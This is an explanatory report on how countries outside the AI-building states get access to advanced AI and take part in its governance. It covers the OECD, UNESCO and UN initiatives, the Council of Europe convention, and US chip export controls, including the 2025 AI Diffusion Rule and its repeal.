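# Global Majority participation in AI governance and fair access to advanced AI

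## Who the Global Majority are, and what access and participation mean

Companies in the United States and China develop almost all of the leading general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, the kind that can each write, program and reason about science. Most other countries depend on these models but cannot build, inspect or fully adapt them. Both findings come from the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the first assessment by a body of 40 scientists that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025.

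Work on this imbalance addresses three questions: why access to advanced AI is so uneven, how the countries absent from rule-making could take part, and how AI can spread without anyone losing control of its dangerous capabilities. Answering one question can make another harder to answer. For example, if a developer publishes a model for anyone to copy, a university in a poor country can use it for the price of the hardware, but so can a criminal group, and the developer cannot recall it from either.

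### The people behind the term

*Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024), a white paper from the Oxford Martin School, defines the "Global AI Majority" as the population of countries mainly in Africa, Latin America, South and Southeast Asia, and parts of Eastern Europe. These regions otherwise have little in common, but they all lack digital infrastructure and compute (the specialised chips and data centres that AI models need), have few AI research jobs, and use models trained mostly on English text. The definition excludes China, which is a frontier state, meaning a country that hosts developers of the most advanced general-purpose models.

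Other writers define the term differently. It comes from writing about race. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, takes it from Rosemary Campbell-Stephens, who applies it to people who are Black, Asian, Brown, of dual heritage or indigenous to the global south, and to those whom others have racialised as ethnic minorities. Her definition includes a Black Londoner but not a Moldovan, whereas the Oxford regions would probably include the Moldovan but not the Londoner. Carnegie keeps the older term "Global South" for states and institutions. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) combines regional and racial definitions. It uses the term for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania with a history of economic marginalisation and racialisation, and appears to include China.

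The choice matters most for China. If China belongs, the Global Majority already has one of the world's two strongest AI industries, and talk of its exclusion makes much less sense. The Oxford definition suits questions about access better for that reason, though on a literal reading it leaves out the Pacific islands, which have some of the weakest AI capacity anywhere. (The word "primarily" in the original leaves room for them.)

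The term "Global Majority" also covers countries with very different options. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, contrasts India and Brazil with Fiji and the Caribbean states. India has a huge domestic market, a working system of public digital services and a role in many negotiations. Brazil could use its presidency of the G20, the forum of large economies, to promote rules that favour development. Many small island states rely on templates from UNESCO or a regional organisation when they write AI policy at all.

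Cai and Guan sort countries by what they can do and by what they want from AI rules, and arrive at four types:

- Most African Union members put development first.
- The Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN adopts outside rules selectively and balances between them.
- India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia seek technological and regulatory autonomy.
- Pacific and Caribbean states work mainly through regional and multilateral bodies.

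They treat capability as the main cause, since it limits which policies a government can realistically choose. They consider the Global South unlikely to act as a single bloc soon, and more likely to coordinate loosely on particular issues, such as affordable compute or data in local languages. The typology misses some differences within groups. ASEAN includes Laos as well as Singapore, where 63 percent of working-age people used generative AI in early 2026, twice the American share, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

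### From chip to daily use

AI reaches a nurse or a shopkeeper through six stages: chips, data centres, training, model weights, a hosted service and daily use. Most countries join at a later stage, but a country can be shut out at any stage, for reasons that differ from one to the next.

**Chips.** Training an advanced model takes many thousands of specialised processors. NVIDIA in the United States designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced ones, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The United Nations panel lists all three steps among those where one provider holds 80 percent or more of the world market. With so few sellers, a handful of governments can use export controls to cut a country off from the market. High prices can also shut out countries that face no such controls.

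**Data centres.** The chips need a building with steady power, cooling and fast network links. Cai and Guan cite a count of about 260 data centres in Africa, less than 6 percent of the American number. This count probably overstates Africa's relative capacity, because it ignores the size of the buildings and the hardware in them. A country without its own data centres can rent capacity abroad, but it then depends on a foreign company and that company's government. The UN panel writes of the "coercive power" of withdrawing compute.

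Training adjusts billions of a model's internal numbers until it predicts its data well. Okolo and Raji cite a projection that training a prominent model will cost a billion dollars by 2027, which nearly no research institution could afford, even in rich countries. Skilled people are also scarce, and large companies in wealthier countries outbid local employers for them. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a paper on joint projects between states, concludes that even mid-sized economies probably cannot overcome these barriers alone and must choose between "dependency and weakness".

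**Model weights.** A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever holds a copy can run and alter the model. The developer's decision matters most at this link. Some companies keep the weights secret, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Downloading the weights doesn't give full control, because nobody can reproduce the model from scratch without the training data and code. Release also doesn't guarantee that people can use what they download, and a university without suitable chips gains little from free weights. *Beyond Release (2025)* therefore distinguishes releasing a model from making it accessible, which includes whether users have the resources and technical skill to use it.

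Most people reach AI through hosted access, where the model runs on computers that belong to its developer or a cloud company, and users send requests over the internet. This is the cheapest form of access because it requires no local hardware to run the model. However, the supplier sets the price, decides which countries to serve, and can monitor what users do or stop the service. *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026) asks the G7 group of rich democracies for enforceable guarantees of "safe and durable access" to compute, data, models and platforms, which implies that present access is neither guaranteed nor certain to last.

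Daily use of AI also depends on local access to electricity, the internet and basic digital skills. Microsoft puts electricity access at 89 percent in the Global South and 98 percent in the Global North. The gaps are much larger for internet access (66 versus 90 percent) and basic digital skills (48 versus 70 percent). Electricity therefore appears to be the smallest of the three barriers, although the electricity figures measure connections and don't account for outages.

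Language is another obstacle, and money alone does not remove it. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but the United Nations panel cites an estimate that only a little over 1,000 have the social, digital and data foundations for meaningful inclusion in AI systems. Microsoft reports that AI use in South Korea surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, a model with much better Korean. Other things may have changed at the same time, so the evidence that language made the difference is suggestive at best. But if language could hold back use in a country as rich and well connected as South Korea, it probably does so more in countries that face several obstacles at once.

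Even daily use of AI does not guarantee a benefit. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The UN panel attributes the success partly to an existing care network that could treat the patients the software flagged. In a district with no eye clinic, the same software would mostly flag patients who had nowhere nearby to get treatment.

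### Four kinds of access

"Access to AI" can therefore refer to quite different things, and a policy that widens one kind may leave the rest untouched.

| Access to | What it allows | What it requires | Who can withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Giving tasks to a finished model | An internet connection and a hosted service, or weights and hardware to run them | The service provider; for open weights, the seller of the hardware |
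| Adapt | Further training on local languages, law or medicine | The weights, or a developer's service for altering its model | The developer, until it releases the weights |
| Test | Checking a model for errors and dangers | Expertise, plus access to the model's internals for deeper tests | The developer |
| Build | Training a new model | Chips, data centres, data, money and researchers | Chip makers, cloud companies and exporting states |

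Public debate focuses on using and building AI models, and testing them gets less attention than it deserves. According to the United Nations panel, companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, and government experts mostly see only the test data that developers choose to share. Some methods examine a model's internal activity to judge, for instance, whether its answers are honest, but outsiders can apply them to a closed model only if its developer grants unusually deep access. A government that can only use a model has to rely on the company's account of how it behaves in Hausa or Quechua. The Global Majority shares this problem with many rich countries, including much of Europe, that also lack the expertise to assess the strongest models.

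### Participation

Participation means having a part in deciding the rules for AI, which is much more than attending meetings. For Okolo and Raji, it requires helping to originate an agreement rather than sitting on the sidelines or signing a text that others drafted. Civil society groups have asked the UN for something similar. CADE's *Civil society oral input calls for inclusive participation in global AI governance* describes a submission asking that participants be able to influence outcomes. The submission came from an initiative led by the Global Network Initiative and a research centre at the National Law University Delhi.

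Access and participation do not always go together. Nigeria may be an example of a country where many people use AI but which has little say in how it is governed. ORF America's *Global AI* lists it with India, Indonesia and Brazil among the countries with the largest and fastest-growing user bases for frontier systems, though Nigeria's population is so large that these users could still be a modest share of it. Okolo and Raji do not include Nigeria in their list of Global Majority countries that support the 2019 AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states. They credit five Latin American countries, but not Nigeria, with helping to draft the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the first binding international agreement on AI. A Nigerian scientist, Rita Orji, sits on the new UN panel, but in a personal capacity.

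Rwanda comes closest to the reverse. In April 2025 it hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa, which drew more than 2,000 delegates from almost 100 countries and produced a declaration that 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed. AI use in Rwanda is probably not widespread, because it is a low-income country and only 27 percent of people in low-income countries are online. Rwanda's influence is also limited, since the declaration gives African governments no power over the companies that build the models.

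Cai and Guan argue that inclusion depends more on capability than on a place in negotiations, because it is easy to add developing countries to a list of signatories but hard to give them the means to evaluate a model or regulate a purchase. They are right that a delegation with no technical staff will struggle to shape a technical rule. But capability does not bring voting power. A country could have good engineers and cheap compute while others still decided what its engineers may download, so a lack of capability and a lack of voting power need separate remedies.

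### Safeguards and dual use

"Safeguards" causes confusion because people use it to mean two different things. Model safeguards are protections for users and the wider public that are built into a model or its service, such as refusals to help with a crime, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring for abuse. Security conditions are what a state or developer requires of a recipient before granting access, such as vetting, regular reporting, or guards and locks at a data centre. In nuclear diplomacy, "safeguards" means inspections of the recipient, which is much closer to the second sense.

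A country can do badly on both counts. A government might accept every security condition attached to a shipment of chips, then use them to run a model whose filters work poorly in the national language. This would satisfy its supplier but leave its citizens exposed to unsafe output. The United Nations panel reports that models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little training data than in English.

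Security conditions exist because advanced AI is dual use, meaning it can serve civilian ends as well as military or harmful ones. A model that finds software flaws can help a bank repair its systems or help a thief break into them, and the two requests can look nearly the same. So can chip purchases for weather forecasting and for weapons design. Adan and colleagues trace the restrictive policies of frontier states to this dilemma. Security also matters to the countries that ask for wider access, which would be among the first to suffer from careless distribution. The UN panel judges the Global South to be disproportionately vulnerable to misuse of AI because it has less capacity to withstand an attack and limit the damage.

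Who bears which risks depends on the form of access. With hosted access, the supplier can monitor for abuse and cut off an attacker, but it can also cut off a health ministry after a dispute between governments. Open weights remove that threat and let sensitive data stay in the country, but they also let anyone remove the model's safeguards through further training, where the developer can't see it. The Oxford white paper seeks a compromise through safety assurance, in effect wider access for countries that can show they will handle it securely.

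## 2019 to 2024: AI rules made in small groups, and the count of absent countries

The OECD adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in May 2019. According to the background notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions and universities met four times in six months to work out the principles, and an OECD committee turned their work into a draft. The principles cover fairness, transparency, security and accountability, and are not legally binding.

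AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the first 42 adherents as the 36 OECD members of the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. None was African. Other countries could adhere later, and White & Case's *AI Watch*, a law firm's tracker, put the total at 46 by July 2021. Egypt is now among them, according to Okolo and Raji. But countries that join later accept a text that others wrote, and only members sit on the OECD Council, which revised the principles in 2023 and 2024. G20 leaders welcomed a version of the principles in June 2019, which extended their reach to China, India, Indonesia and South Africa, none of which belongs to the OECD.

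UNESCO, the UN body for education, science and culture, had a far larger membership, now 194 states. In 2021 it adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which isn't binding either, as Chesterman (2026) notes in the review essay *Architecture Without an Architect*. The Recommendation has still had some influence. Okolo and Raji report that the Santiago Declaration, which Latin American and Caribbean governments issued in 2023, adopted all ten of UNESCO's principles.

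After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, attention moved to the most capable models and to smaller groups of states. In 2023 the G7's Hiroshima process, a Japanese project, produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN’s blueprint*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution in Washington, Kerry (2024) traces the code partly to commitments that the White House had already secured from leading developers. A "Friends Group" of 53 nations later endorsed the code.

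Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 drew a more mixed group of countries. Twenty-eight countries, including China, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and the European Union signed its declaration, which was also voluntary. The more lasting result was a set of government institutes for testing new models. Kerry names six, in Britain, the United States, South Korea, Canada, Japan and France.

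### The treaty that is not yet in force

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, wrote the only treaty in this group and opened it for signature in September 2024. All 46 members took part in the drafting. Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding AI* also lists as participants the European Union, the organisation's observer states (including Mexico and the United States) and six non-members, among them Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay.

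The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026. Of the five Latin American countries that helped draft the text, only Uruguay has signed. No country in Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia has signed.

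Most of those countries cannot join yet. The Council of Europe makes countries from the rest of the world eligible only once the convention is in force, so Kenya has to wait for at least four more ratifications, three of which must come from Council of Europe members. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives two likely reasons for the delay. Ratification takes parliamentary time, and entry into force would set up a conference of the parties to interpret the text and monitor how governments apply it. Under the general law of treaties, signatories must already avoid acts that would defeat the convention's purpose, but this duty is much weaker than the "legally binding" label suggests.

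### Counting who was absent

The best-known measure of who was missing comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The body had 39 members from 33 countries, who served in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They took seven initiatives from outside the UN and checked which of the 193 UN member states were party to each:

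- the OECD principles (2019)
- the G20 principles (2019)
- the drafting group for the Council of Europe convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a forum that the G7 started (2022)
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the ministerial declaration from the follow-up summit in Seoul (2024)

Seven states were party to all seven initiatives: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another seven were party to five or six, 17 to three or four, and 44 to one or two. The remaining 118 were party to none.

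| UN regional group | Member states | Party to none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| African | 54 | 48 | 89% |

The count of seven countries that were party to every initiative on the list is less informative than it seems. The list includes a G7 statement, which only G7 members can be party to, so seven was the maximum possible. The count of 118 countries that were party to none is more informative, because G20 membership, adherence to the OECD principles, or a signature at Bletchley or Seoul would each have removed a country from it.

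The figure of 118 countries depends on which initiatives the advisory body counted. It left out UNESCO's recommendation and the General Assembly's resolutions, which nearly every state had a chance to shape, and regional texts such as the African Union's AI strategy. It also didn't count a country as a party merely because the European Union or African Union was one. These choices are reasonable for a study of interregional groups, but they mean that the 118 countries were absent from those groups, not from all AI diplomacy. The count also gives every state equal weight, regardless of population. India, China, Brazil and Indonesia are all in the G20, so the share of the world's people whose governments had joined none of these groups is well below 118 out of 193.

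The count doesn't measure influence. It gives equal weight to a state that was present for two years of drafting at the Council of Europe and one that endorsed a finished declaration in Seoul. By Okolo and Raji's stricter standard of participation, many of the 75 states that were party to at least one initiative probably had little part in it.

Kerry, writing about a leaked draft, objected that the count overlooked ways poorer countries take part. He named 19 Global South states that were active in the OECD, the Global Partnership, the Hiroshima Friends Group or the Bletchley process. But his list has much the same gaps as the advisory body's table. It includes only three African countries (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and no Caribbean or Pacific island state.

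Several of the groups are open to new members, so the gap could close over time. The advisory body doubted that it would close fast enough, and the Global Partnership's record so far supports that doubt. In its 2024 New Delhi Declaration, the partnership called for more low- and middle-income members, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). It partnered with the OECD that July, and their combined membership of 44 included India, Brazil and Senegal. The OECD lists two countries as joining since then, Malta and Saudi Arabia, and both are high-income.

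### The General Assembly takes up AI

In 2024 the rivalry between the United States and China reached the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. The Assembly adopted an American-led resolution in March, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, and a Chinese-led one in July, on international cooperation to build AI capacity. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) write in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that both resolutions put development first and that each country backed the other's. They think both governments saw a geopolitical opportunity in poorer countries' demand for AI.

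The American text offered developing countries help in using AI for the UN's development goals, and the Chinese text offered help with skills and capacity. But Assembly resolutions don't oblige anyone to pay for such help. Two months after the second resolution, the advisory body still found no global fund with the size and mandate to build AI capacity. It estimated that this would take $350 million to $1 billion a year, less than 1 percent of estimated private investment in AI in 2023.

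The Global Digital Compact followed on 22 September 2024, as part of the UN's wider Pact for the Future. It took up two of the advisory body's recommendations, a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance, which got under way in 2025 and 2026. It also began what Kerry and colleagues call an "exploration" of a UN role in funding capacity-building. Chesterman, who was the advisory body's principal researcher, recalls that states at the summit had no appetite for ambitious new institutions "and even less money".

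His essay also contrasts two of the Compact's paragraphs. In one, states commit to bringing their digital legislation into line with international law, including human rights law, by 2030. In the other, they merely "call on" technology companies to respect human rights. The Compact therefore gave developing countries a place to talk with other governments, but very little power over the companies whose models they use.

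### Is a small group better?

Kerry favors small groups because AI has advanced furthest in the G7 countries, so they have the most urgent need to act and the resources to do it, and because like-minded states can move faster than 193 governments with very different interests. Supporters of wider participation argue that it makes rules more legitimate and brings in local knowledge, and that rules may fail unless nearly everyone applies them.

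The OECD adopted its AI principles about a year after agreeing to form an expert group, which is quick for diplomacy. UN talks on autonomous weapons have had a formal expert group since 2017 and have made halting progress at best. This contrast looks like good evidence for Kerry, but Chesterman observes that the more capable governments in those talks were of deploying such weapons, the less willing they tended to be to accept even non-binding commitments. If so, powerful states cause much of the delay, and they would also be in any small group that mattered.

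Fast drafting hasn't always led to fast results either. The Council of Europe's convention is not in force two years after it opened for signature. Britain and the United States had both renamed their safety institutes within two years of the Bletchley summit, and the 2025 summit replaced "safety" in its title with "action".

**Capability.** It makes sense for the countries that can build a dangerous system to agree on limits first, which supports a small group that includes China, as Bletchley did. Kerry and colleagues make a similar argument about military AI, where they think no broader consensus is possible until the United States and China agree. This reasoning is a weak defence of most of the groups that wrote the rules, since China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD.

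**Legitimacy.** The effects of AI "risk being imposed on most people without their having any say", according to a UN press release quoted in IISD's *Secretary-General’s Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*. Kerry replies that other states participate indirectly because the G7 invites leaders from the African Union and elsewhere to its summits, but these guests do not decide the text. Kerry himself also notes that the OECD's definitions have ended up in European Union law and General Assembly resolutions, which makes it less convincing to argue that voluntary principles impose nothing on countries that didn't write them.

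Chesterman argues that private firms make many of the most important decisions, such as what to build, how quickly, with what protections and when to release it. A country could therefore gain a full vote in every forum on the advisory body's list and still have no say in any of these decisions.

**Local knowledge.** The advisory body named subjects that certain regions care about and that the major initiatives had largely neglected:

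- access to compute
- the governance of training data
- help with building capacity
- discrimination against marginalised groups
- AI in armed conflict

The African Union's 2024 strategy shows what other authors might have added to AI rules made in small groups. According to Okolo and Raji, environmental damage is one of its four main categories of risk. This includes electronic waste and data centres' demand for water, on a continent that already lives with pollution from mining and oil. Another category covers risks to African values, such as the loss of indigenous knowledge.

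Kerry replies that only a small group of experts has most of the data about AI, so a broad body has little to work with. This is a fair point about what an unreleased model can do, but a much weaker one about how a lending or policing system behaves in a particular country, where the developer may know less than the local regulator.

Chesterman thinks the best argument for inclusion may be that some rules need every country to take part. A company that dislikes one country's rules can move to a more permissive country, and attackers can hide where they operate, as they do in cybercrime. The advisory body similarly thinks states can enforce "red lines", or outright prohibitions, only with global agreement.

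How far this holds depends on the rule. A limit on training the most advanced models needs only the few countries with enough chips and money to train them, but a ban on a harmful use needs cooperation almost everywhere, because people can use a model far from where it was built. The advisory body notes that the cost of any given AI system falls over time, even as the most advanced ones get more expensive. A danger that five governments could contain this year may therefore take fifty to contain in a few years. The advisory body accepts that selective groups are understandable at an early stage. This reasoning supports that view, provided that the groups bring in other countries before the technology spreads.

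The remaining disagreement is about whether wide membership or demanding rules should come first. Kerry and colleagues warn that broader groups have less common ground, so they expect the deepest cooperation among allies. Chesterman points to human rights, where states deliberately began with commitments that included many countries but required little of them, and norms developed from there over the twentieth century. That approach can work, but it took decades, and Chesterman doubts there is that much time with AI.

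### The cost of taking part

Kerry sees overlapping forums as a strength, because if one fails another can carry on. But they also give a small foreign ministry more meetings to staff. Kerry cites a Council of Europe count of some 450 AI governance initiatives, and the advisory body found that the number of AI-related technical standards rose from 3 in 2018 to 117 by mid-2024. When two meetings clash, a large delegation can send a lawyer to one and an engineer to the other. A mission of three diplomats, who also cover trade and climate, will probably have to skip one, and may go to the other without anyone who can judge a technical clause. Kerry and colleagues recognise the problem in technical standards bodies, where they want broader access for low- and middle-income countries.

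Okolo and Raji would start with training, through policy research centres at local universities, fellowships, and courses for officials. Some of this exists. The Global Center on AI Governance opened in South Africa in 2024, and a group called AI Safety Asia teaches civil servants. But a new fellow is unlikely to be ready to negotiate within a year or two. A travel fund, which they also propose, would work sooner, as would holding more of the discussions in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo or Jakarta rather than London, New York, Paris and Tokyo.

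Language is another barrier. The OECD's principles have official versions only in English and French. The UN has six official languages, but its informal consultations often have no translation, according to *Global Goals, Local Realities* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025), an opinion piece by an environmental scientist who has worked with several UN agencies. He adds that nearly three billion people speak none of the six. This matters more for community groups than for diplomats, who will almost always speak at least one. But a diplomat who has to argue over wording in a third language without an interpreter is still at a disadvantage. Rahimi-Midani suggests AI translation as a cheap remedy. It would probably help Portuguese speakers well before speakers of languages with little digital text.

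Money and translation do not help a government that never sees the draft. According to Rahimi-Midani, a small circle of diplomats largely writes UN texts behind closed doors, and they may invite written comments but do not have to act on them. He faults the Compact for setting up the panel and the dialogue without concrete guidance on making either inclusive.

Small states can get around some of this by pooling their efforts. The Commonwealth's AI consortium, which Rwanda leads, includes Fiji, Seychelles and Antigua and Barbuda. A bloc like this could send one well-prepared negotiator where its members could not each afford their own. The members would first have to agree on a position. The forum would also have to let the bloc speak for them, which is why Okolo and Raji want regional working groups with rotating leadership and "real decision-making power". Each forum's existing members would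 have to agree to share that power.

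## 2022 to 2025: chip export controls sort countries into tiers

The United States largely decides alone who may buy advanced chips, and no forum on the advisory body's list makes that decision. It acts through the Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of its Commerce Department. The bureau began in October 2022 with controls on sales to China. In January 2025 it published a plan to ration chips in about 150 other countries, then withdrew it four months later without enforcing it. Narrower rules took effect in November 2026.

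### How a chip control works

US rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. NVIDIA rates its H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 989 × 16, or 15,824.

The strictest category covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance is high enough relative to their area. Without that second test, a buyer could get much the same result by linking many small chips together.

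A company must apply for a licence to ship such a chip to a controlled destination, and for some destinations the bureau's default is to refuse. The requirement also covers resales between foreign countries and chips made abroad with certain American technology, so a Taiwanese factory and a Malaysian buyer may both have to follow an American regulation.

Sellers also have to check who owns the buyer. Since October 2023, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo has needed a licence wherever it takes delivery.

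Controls aimed at China reach third countries because Chinese companies can get computing power through them. A trader can buy chips there and ship them to China, a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary can buy them, or the company can rent time on chips abroad over the internet. To stop traders from shipping chips on to China, the bureau extended its licence requirements to 43 countries in October 2023, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. They included Vietnam, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, none of which was under a US arms embargo.

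### The AI Diffusion Rule

The rule of January 2025, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, came out in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency. It required a licence for advanced chips everywhere in the world and then made exceptions, which sorted countries into three tiers:

- **Top tier:** the United States and 18 allies, such as Japan, Germany and Australia. Companies based there could generally buy without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. No country in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or Southeast Asia was in this tier.
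- **Middle tier:** the roughly 150 countries on neither of the other lists, which included India, Brazil, Nigeria, Indonesia and most of the Global Majority.
- **Bottom tier:** Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, where the bureau would presume to refuse. Besides China and Russia, the list in Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025) includes Afghanistan, Cambodia, Myanmar, Cuba, Haiti and Nicaragua. It also has at least six African countries, among them the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Somalia.

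Buyers in the middle tier had three main routes to chips, each with its own limit. The H100 equivalents below are the rule's figures divided by 15,824.

| Route | Limit in TPP | Roughly how many H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, per country for 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences, if the government gave security assurances | Up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
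| Approved national operator, per company in each country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

The country cap works out to 49,924 H100s, which Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* rounds to 50,000. The operator limits work out to almost exactly 40,000 and 320,000, so officials were probably counting in H100s when they set them. But the rule set the limits in TPP, so a newer chip with twice the performance would have counted twice as much toward them.

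The exemption for small orders suited universities and research organisations, which Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) gives as examples. Buyers needed no licence but had to certify that they were within the limit. The exemption did not cover sales through distributors, which could have excluded many buyers in small markets, where a university may well have to buy from a local reseller.

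Chips installed under ordinary licences counted towards a country's cap, which covered the total up to the end of 2027. A government could have its cap raised by up to 100 percent if it gave Washington suitable assurances about protecting the chips.

**Trusted data-centre operators.** A company from any country outside the bottom tier could apply to become a "national validated end user". If it passed a security review, its chips no longer counted against the country cap. By 2027 one such company could have held more than six times as many chips in a country as all ordinary licence holders there combined. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the limits for these companies about a year behind the cluster sizes it expected the most advanced models to need.

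Companies from top-tier countries could apply for a "universal" authorisation to build in many countries. They had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in the top tier and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. If the big American cloud companies had used this route, all the middle-tier countries together could have hosted at most a quarter of their AI computing power.

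The rule also introduced the first US export control on model weights. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, except open-weight models. The rule placed no new restriction on hosted access, so a company in Kenya could have kept using an American model over the internet. The control limited where developers could store the weights, which also affected where they could run the model.

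### How much the cap would have mattered

Every country in the middle tier had the same cap, whatever its population. The cap allowed about one H100 for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 19 in Fiji.

Most small or poor countries would have run out of money long before they reached the cap of 50,000 chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, that many chips would cost $1.5 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. The cap would have mattered far more to India, Brazil, Malaysia and Indonesia, which had realistic plans for large data centres. Elsewhere, the paperwork was probably a bigger burden than the cap, because each licence application needed a firm purchase order and most licences were to last only a year.

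### The case for the rule, and the evidence of diversion

The bureau argued that if it controlled only some destinations, Chinese companies would buy through the others. It cited press and other public reports that they had used foreign subsidiaries to do this. It also worried about theft of model weights, which a thief can copy and send anywhere instantly.

Trade patterns give some support to claims that chips were smuggled into China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced AI chips as the controls on China tightened. But import figures can't show how many of these chips went on to China. Chinese companies could apparently rent computing power in these countries legally, so much of the new demand may have come from data centres built to serve them. That would not be smuggling,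 but it would still undermine the purpose of the controls, because the companies could train models offshore.

Evidence about individual cases is more direct, though still incomplete. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, says in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* that in most cases reported over the past two years, chips or computing power reached Chinese companies through Southeast Asia. The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company accused of funnelling NVIDIA chips to China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

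This is a reasonable case for closer checks in a few trading hubs, but a much weaker one for a cap on Ghana or Bolivia. The bureau's best reply is that traders would move to whichever country it left out, as they had arguably done since 2022. But small-scale smuggling can go through a country with fewer than 50,000 chips, and a national cap does not stop shipments that stay below it.

### The case against it

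NVIDIA called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and said it would do nothing for American security while squandering the country's technological lead. NVIDIA stood to lose sales, so its opinion alone is weak evidence. But *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that some governments friendly to the United States also protested.

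The tiers were hard to defend as a measure of risk. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier. Germany was included but Poland and Portugal were not, although goods move freely among all three. The bureau gave two criteria for the top tier: whether a government had measures against diversion, and whether the country's companies would use AI to advance the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its partners. A country with excellent customs enforcement could therefore be left out for reasons unrelated to smuggling.

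Critics also warned that rationing would push buyers towards Chinese suppliers. This is plausible for countries that could afford more chips than the cap allowed, and an Eco-Business opinion piece, *The US-China AI chip war*, presents the choice between American and Chinese technology as a real dilemma for Southeast Asia. But the rule never took practical effect, so nobody could observe whether it made buyers switch. Switching would also have required China to have enough good chips to sell, and an attractive Chinese open-weight model is not evidence that it did.

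### From rationing to export promotion

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security published *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The Trump administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025).

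The 2023 licence requirements for third countries remained in force, and the bureau issued new guidance on the day of the withdrawal. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three documents, which cover chips used to train AI models, preventing diversion, and how an existing US prohibition applies to China's advanced chips. Under the last of these, a country could also face US restrictions if it bought Chinese hardware.

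In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order requiring the Commerce Department to create an American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies propose complete packages of American AI technology for particular countries. Each package combines chips and data-centre equipment with data systems, models, security measures and applications, for example in health care or farming. The government can support the packages it selects with loans and guarantees, but they must still comply with export controls.

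This could help a government that has money for chips but no engineers to build a working service around them. It would also make the government depend on one country's suppliers at nearly every stage from chip to daily use. The Diffusion Rule limited how much a country could buy, whereas the export programme is more likely to affect whom it buys from.

### The rules in force in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule. The country cap, the model-weight control and the small-order exemption are gone. (A separate US order of June 2026 dealt with access to two Anthropic models.)

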